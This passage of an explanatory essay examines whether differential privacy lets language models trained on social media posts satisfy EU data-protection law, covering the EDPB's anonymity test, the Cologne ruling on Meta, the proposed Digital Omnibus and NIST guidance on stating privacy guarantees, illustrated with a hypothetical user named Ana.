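The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, addressed this argument in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because some of that data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Regulators have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

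1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant too.

Both conditions have to hold "for any data subject", meaning each person whose data the developer used. Regulators must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and any other information that person may have. They may therefore expect a model that anyone can download to resist attacks better than one that only a company's employees can use.

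If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation. Operators would still have to follow the GDPR when they process new personal data, such as users' prompts.

The European Data Protection Board gives differential privacy as an example of a technique that regulators should look for in a model's training, but no single measure settles whether the model is anonymous. The board also warns that if a model resists known attacks, that is evidence only about those attacks. A developer who can't document a claim of anonymity may be breaking the GDPR's accountability rule.

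### Would a record-level guarantee be enough?

DP fits parts of this test unusually well because its guarantee holds for every record, including outliers. By contrast, Google's search for memorised text in VaultGemma estimated an average, which could hide a few badly exposed people.

For Ana's phone number, a record-level guarantee might be enough. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but a regulator would probably accept a chance of about 7 in ten million. That is the highest chance that a single guess is right at ε = 2, if only one sequence contains the number.

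It would not be enough for her employer's name, which appears in all 12 of her sequences. At a combined ε of 8, the most favourable estimate for those sequences, the budget alone would allow an attacker's chance of success to rise from 30% to more than 99.9%. The real risk may be much lower, but the developer would need other evidence to show it. The test applies to each person, so a guarantee for each record cannot by itself show that a model is anonymous for somebody with many posts.

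Making the user the unit of privacy would help, but it would not fully match the law either. The GDPR protects information that relates to Ana, whoever wrote it, so Ben's reply counts as her personal data as well as his. Fixed-graph privacy comes closer to the legal definition than user-level privacy based on authorship, if replies and mentions are attributed carefully.

The EDPB also says that a model's outputs should not relate to the people in its training data. On a strict reading, a chatbot that can name the German chancellor fails this test, and DP would not change that, because it is designed to preserve facts that thousands of records share. A useful general-purpose chatbot may never be anonymous in this sense. Its developer would then need a lawful basis for running the model as well as for training it.

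### The Cologne ruling

Meta relies on its "legitimate interests", according to its policy as quoted in PPC Land's *Meta to use public posts to train AI models* (2025). A company can use this legal basis only if it has a real and lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

On 23 May 2025, four days before Meta's policy took effect, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the training. The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest after a preliminary examination. It reasoned that the training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, that search engines could already find the posts, and that users could object or make their posts private. A decision in urgent proceedings doesn't settle how other courts should rule.

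The EDPB's opinion gives regulators a general framework and leaves them to assess particular companies. Meta therefore overstates the opinion when it says that it affirmed that Meta's original approach met its legal obligations.

Differential privacy could matter at the second step, because processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. A critic could cite VaultGemma as proof that private training at scale is possible. Meta could answer that VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size, so private training doesn't achieve the same purpose. Given current results, Meta would have the stronger argument for a general chatbot, but perhaps not for a small model that suggests the next word.

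### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may write this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that includes an article on AI training. The member states opposed that article in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes a version of it.

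The change is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions can negotiate. That date may be optimistic, because in early October Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

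*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the member states' version would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test and the right to object would remain. Sensitive information, such as Ana's surgery, would be allowed in the training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. DP-SGD could help the company meet that last duty, and it would also limit leaks of sensitive details the company had never noticed.

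White confirms in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the definition of personal data would stay the same, so the EDPB's test would probably survive. But under a new article, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. Posts that Ana wrote under an invented name might qualify for this exception. Given Lermen and colleagues' results, though, a recipient with a capable language model would struggle to argue that it couldn't identify her.

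The campaign group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the stated safeguards only repeat existing duties. The first criticism is weaker because the balancing test still applies. Antipov (2026), in *Поздравляем, мы теперь биоматериал для ChatGPT*, lists protections that the Commission proposed and a September draft removed from the article, including an unconditional right to object and a duty to minimise personal data during training. The minimisation duty would have given regulators an obvious reason to ask about DP. The member states' version does not appear to require any measured limit on what a model can leak.

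### What a developer should state

A regulator who receives a DP claim needs a way to judge it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, is the US government's advice on how to do this. It gives an example of a claim buyers might meet, in which a software vendor promises that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible.

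Near and colleagues arrange the factors to check in a pyramid and warn of "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. The privacy unit and ε are side by side near the top, and both depend on the factors below them, such as correct algorithms and secure storage of the original data.

A guarantee with a smaller ε can be weaker. Under group privacy, ε = 1 per post implies only ε = 40 for Ana's 40 posts together, which is far weaker than ε = 4 per person.

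A useful statement for a model trained on social media text would cover eight items. The examples describe an imaginary model trained on Ana's network.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | The text of all training messages that involve one account, up to ten messages |
| Adjacency | The other dataset has blanks in place of those messages, but the same people are involved in each |
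| ε and δ | ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for all ten messages together |
| Accountant | Privacy loss distributions for Poisson sampling, which the training code also uses |
| Copies | Reposts and repeated samples count towards the limit of ten |
| Shared messages | Each message counts for its author, the person answered and every tagged account, but not for people named without a tag |
| Graph data | The training text contains no follow lists, and follower counts played no part in choosing it |
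| Steps outside the accounting | The tokeniser, the removal of duplicates and 20 tuning runs used the same posts without DP |

Ana could work out from this statement that the guarantee covers Ben's reply but not a post in which Carla names her without tagging her. She could also see that using two accounts would double her ε to 8 and that the guarantee does not hide whom she talks to.

Some laws already require developers to describe their training data. California's AB 2013 requires documentation on matters such as sources and personal information, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The law does not require a privacy budget. xAI has challenged it, and the case was before an appeals court in mid-2026.

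### Do public posts need this protection?

Meta argues that its models need public posts to learn dialects, local knowledge and how different countries use humour. Users chose to publish these posts, and Meta offers a form for anyone who objects. The FDPIC also thinks users share responsibility for their own settings. On this view, DP would make a model worse to protect text that anybody can already read.

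Private training would lose some of the things Meta wants. The model would still learn a dialect with a million writers, but probably not one village's jokes.

Brown and colleagues argue that privacy depends on context. Sharing something with one audience does not permit passing it to another, so text is not free to use just because it is accessible. Ana published her number for people who might buy a bicycle that week. A chatbot that gives it to a stranger two years later is sharing it in a setting she never chose. Search engines can do this too, but deleting the advertisement eventually removes it from their results, while a model already trained on it is unaffected.

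European law partly supports this view. The EDPB tells regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data are online. It also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court on sensitive data, such as health information. The exception for data that people have made public themselves applies only if they did so intentionally, through a clear affirmative action. Privacy International adds that hardly anyone who posted before 2022 could have expected their posts to be used to train language models.

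Consent is also a weak answer because people can't foresee what a model will infer. Solove describes research that inferred mental illness from social media posts and predicted drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy. DP does little to prevent such inferences, which rely on general patterns. Brown and colleagues doubt that DP can provide meaningful privacy for language at all, so they argue for choosing different training text rather than adding noise during training.

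Publication is a good reason to let a model learn a politician's announcement, and DP would do little to prevent that because many other people repeat the news. It is a much weaker reason in Ana's case. She chose to publish her phone number, but Ben made her surgery public, and no privacy setting on her account could have stopped him.
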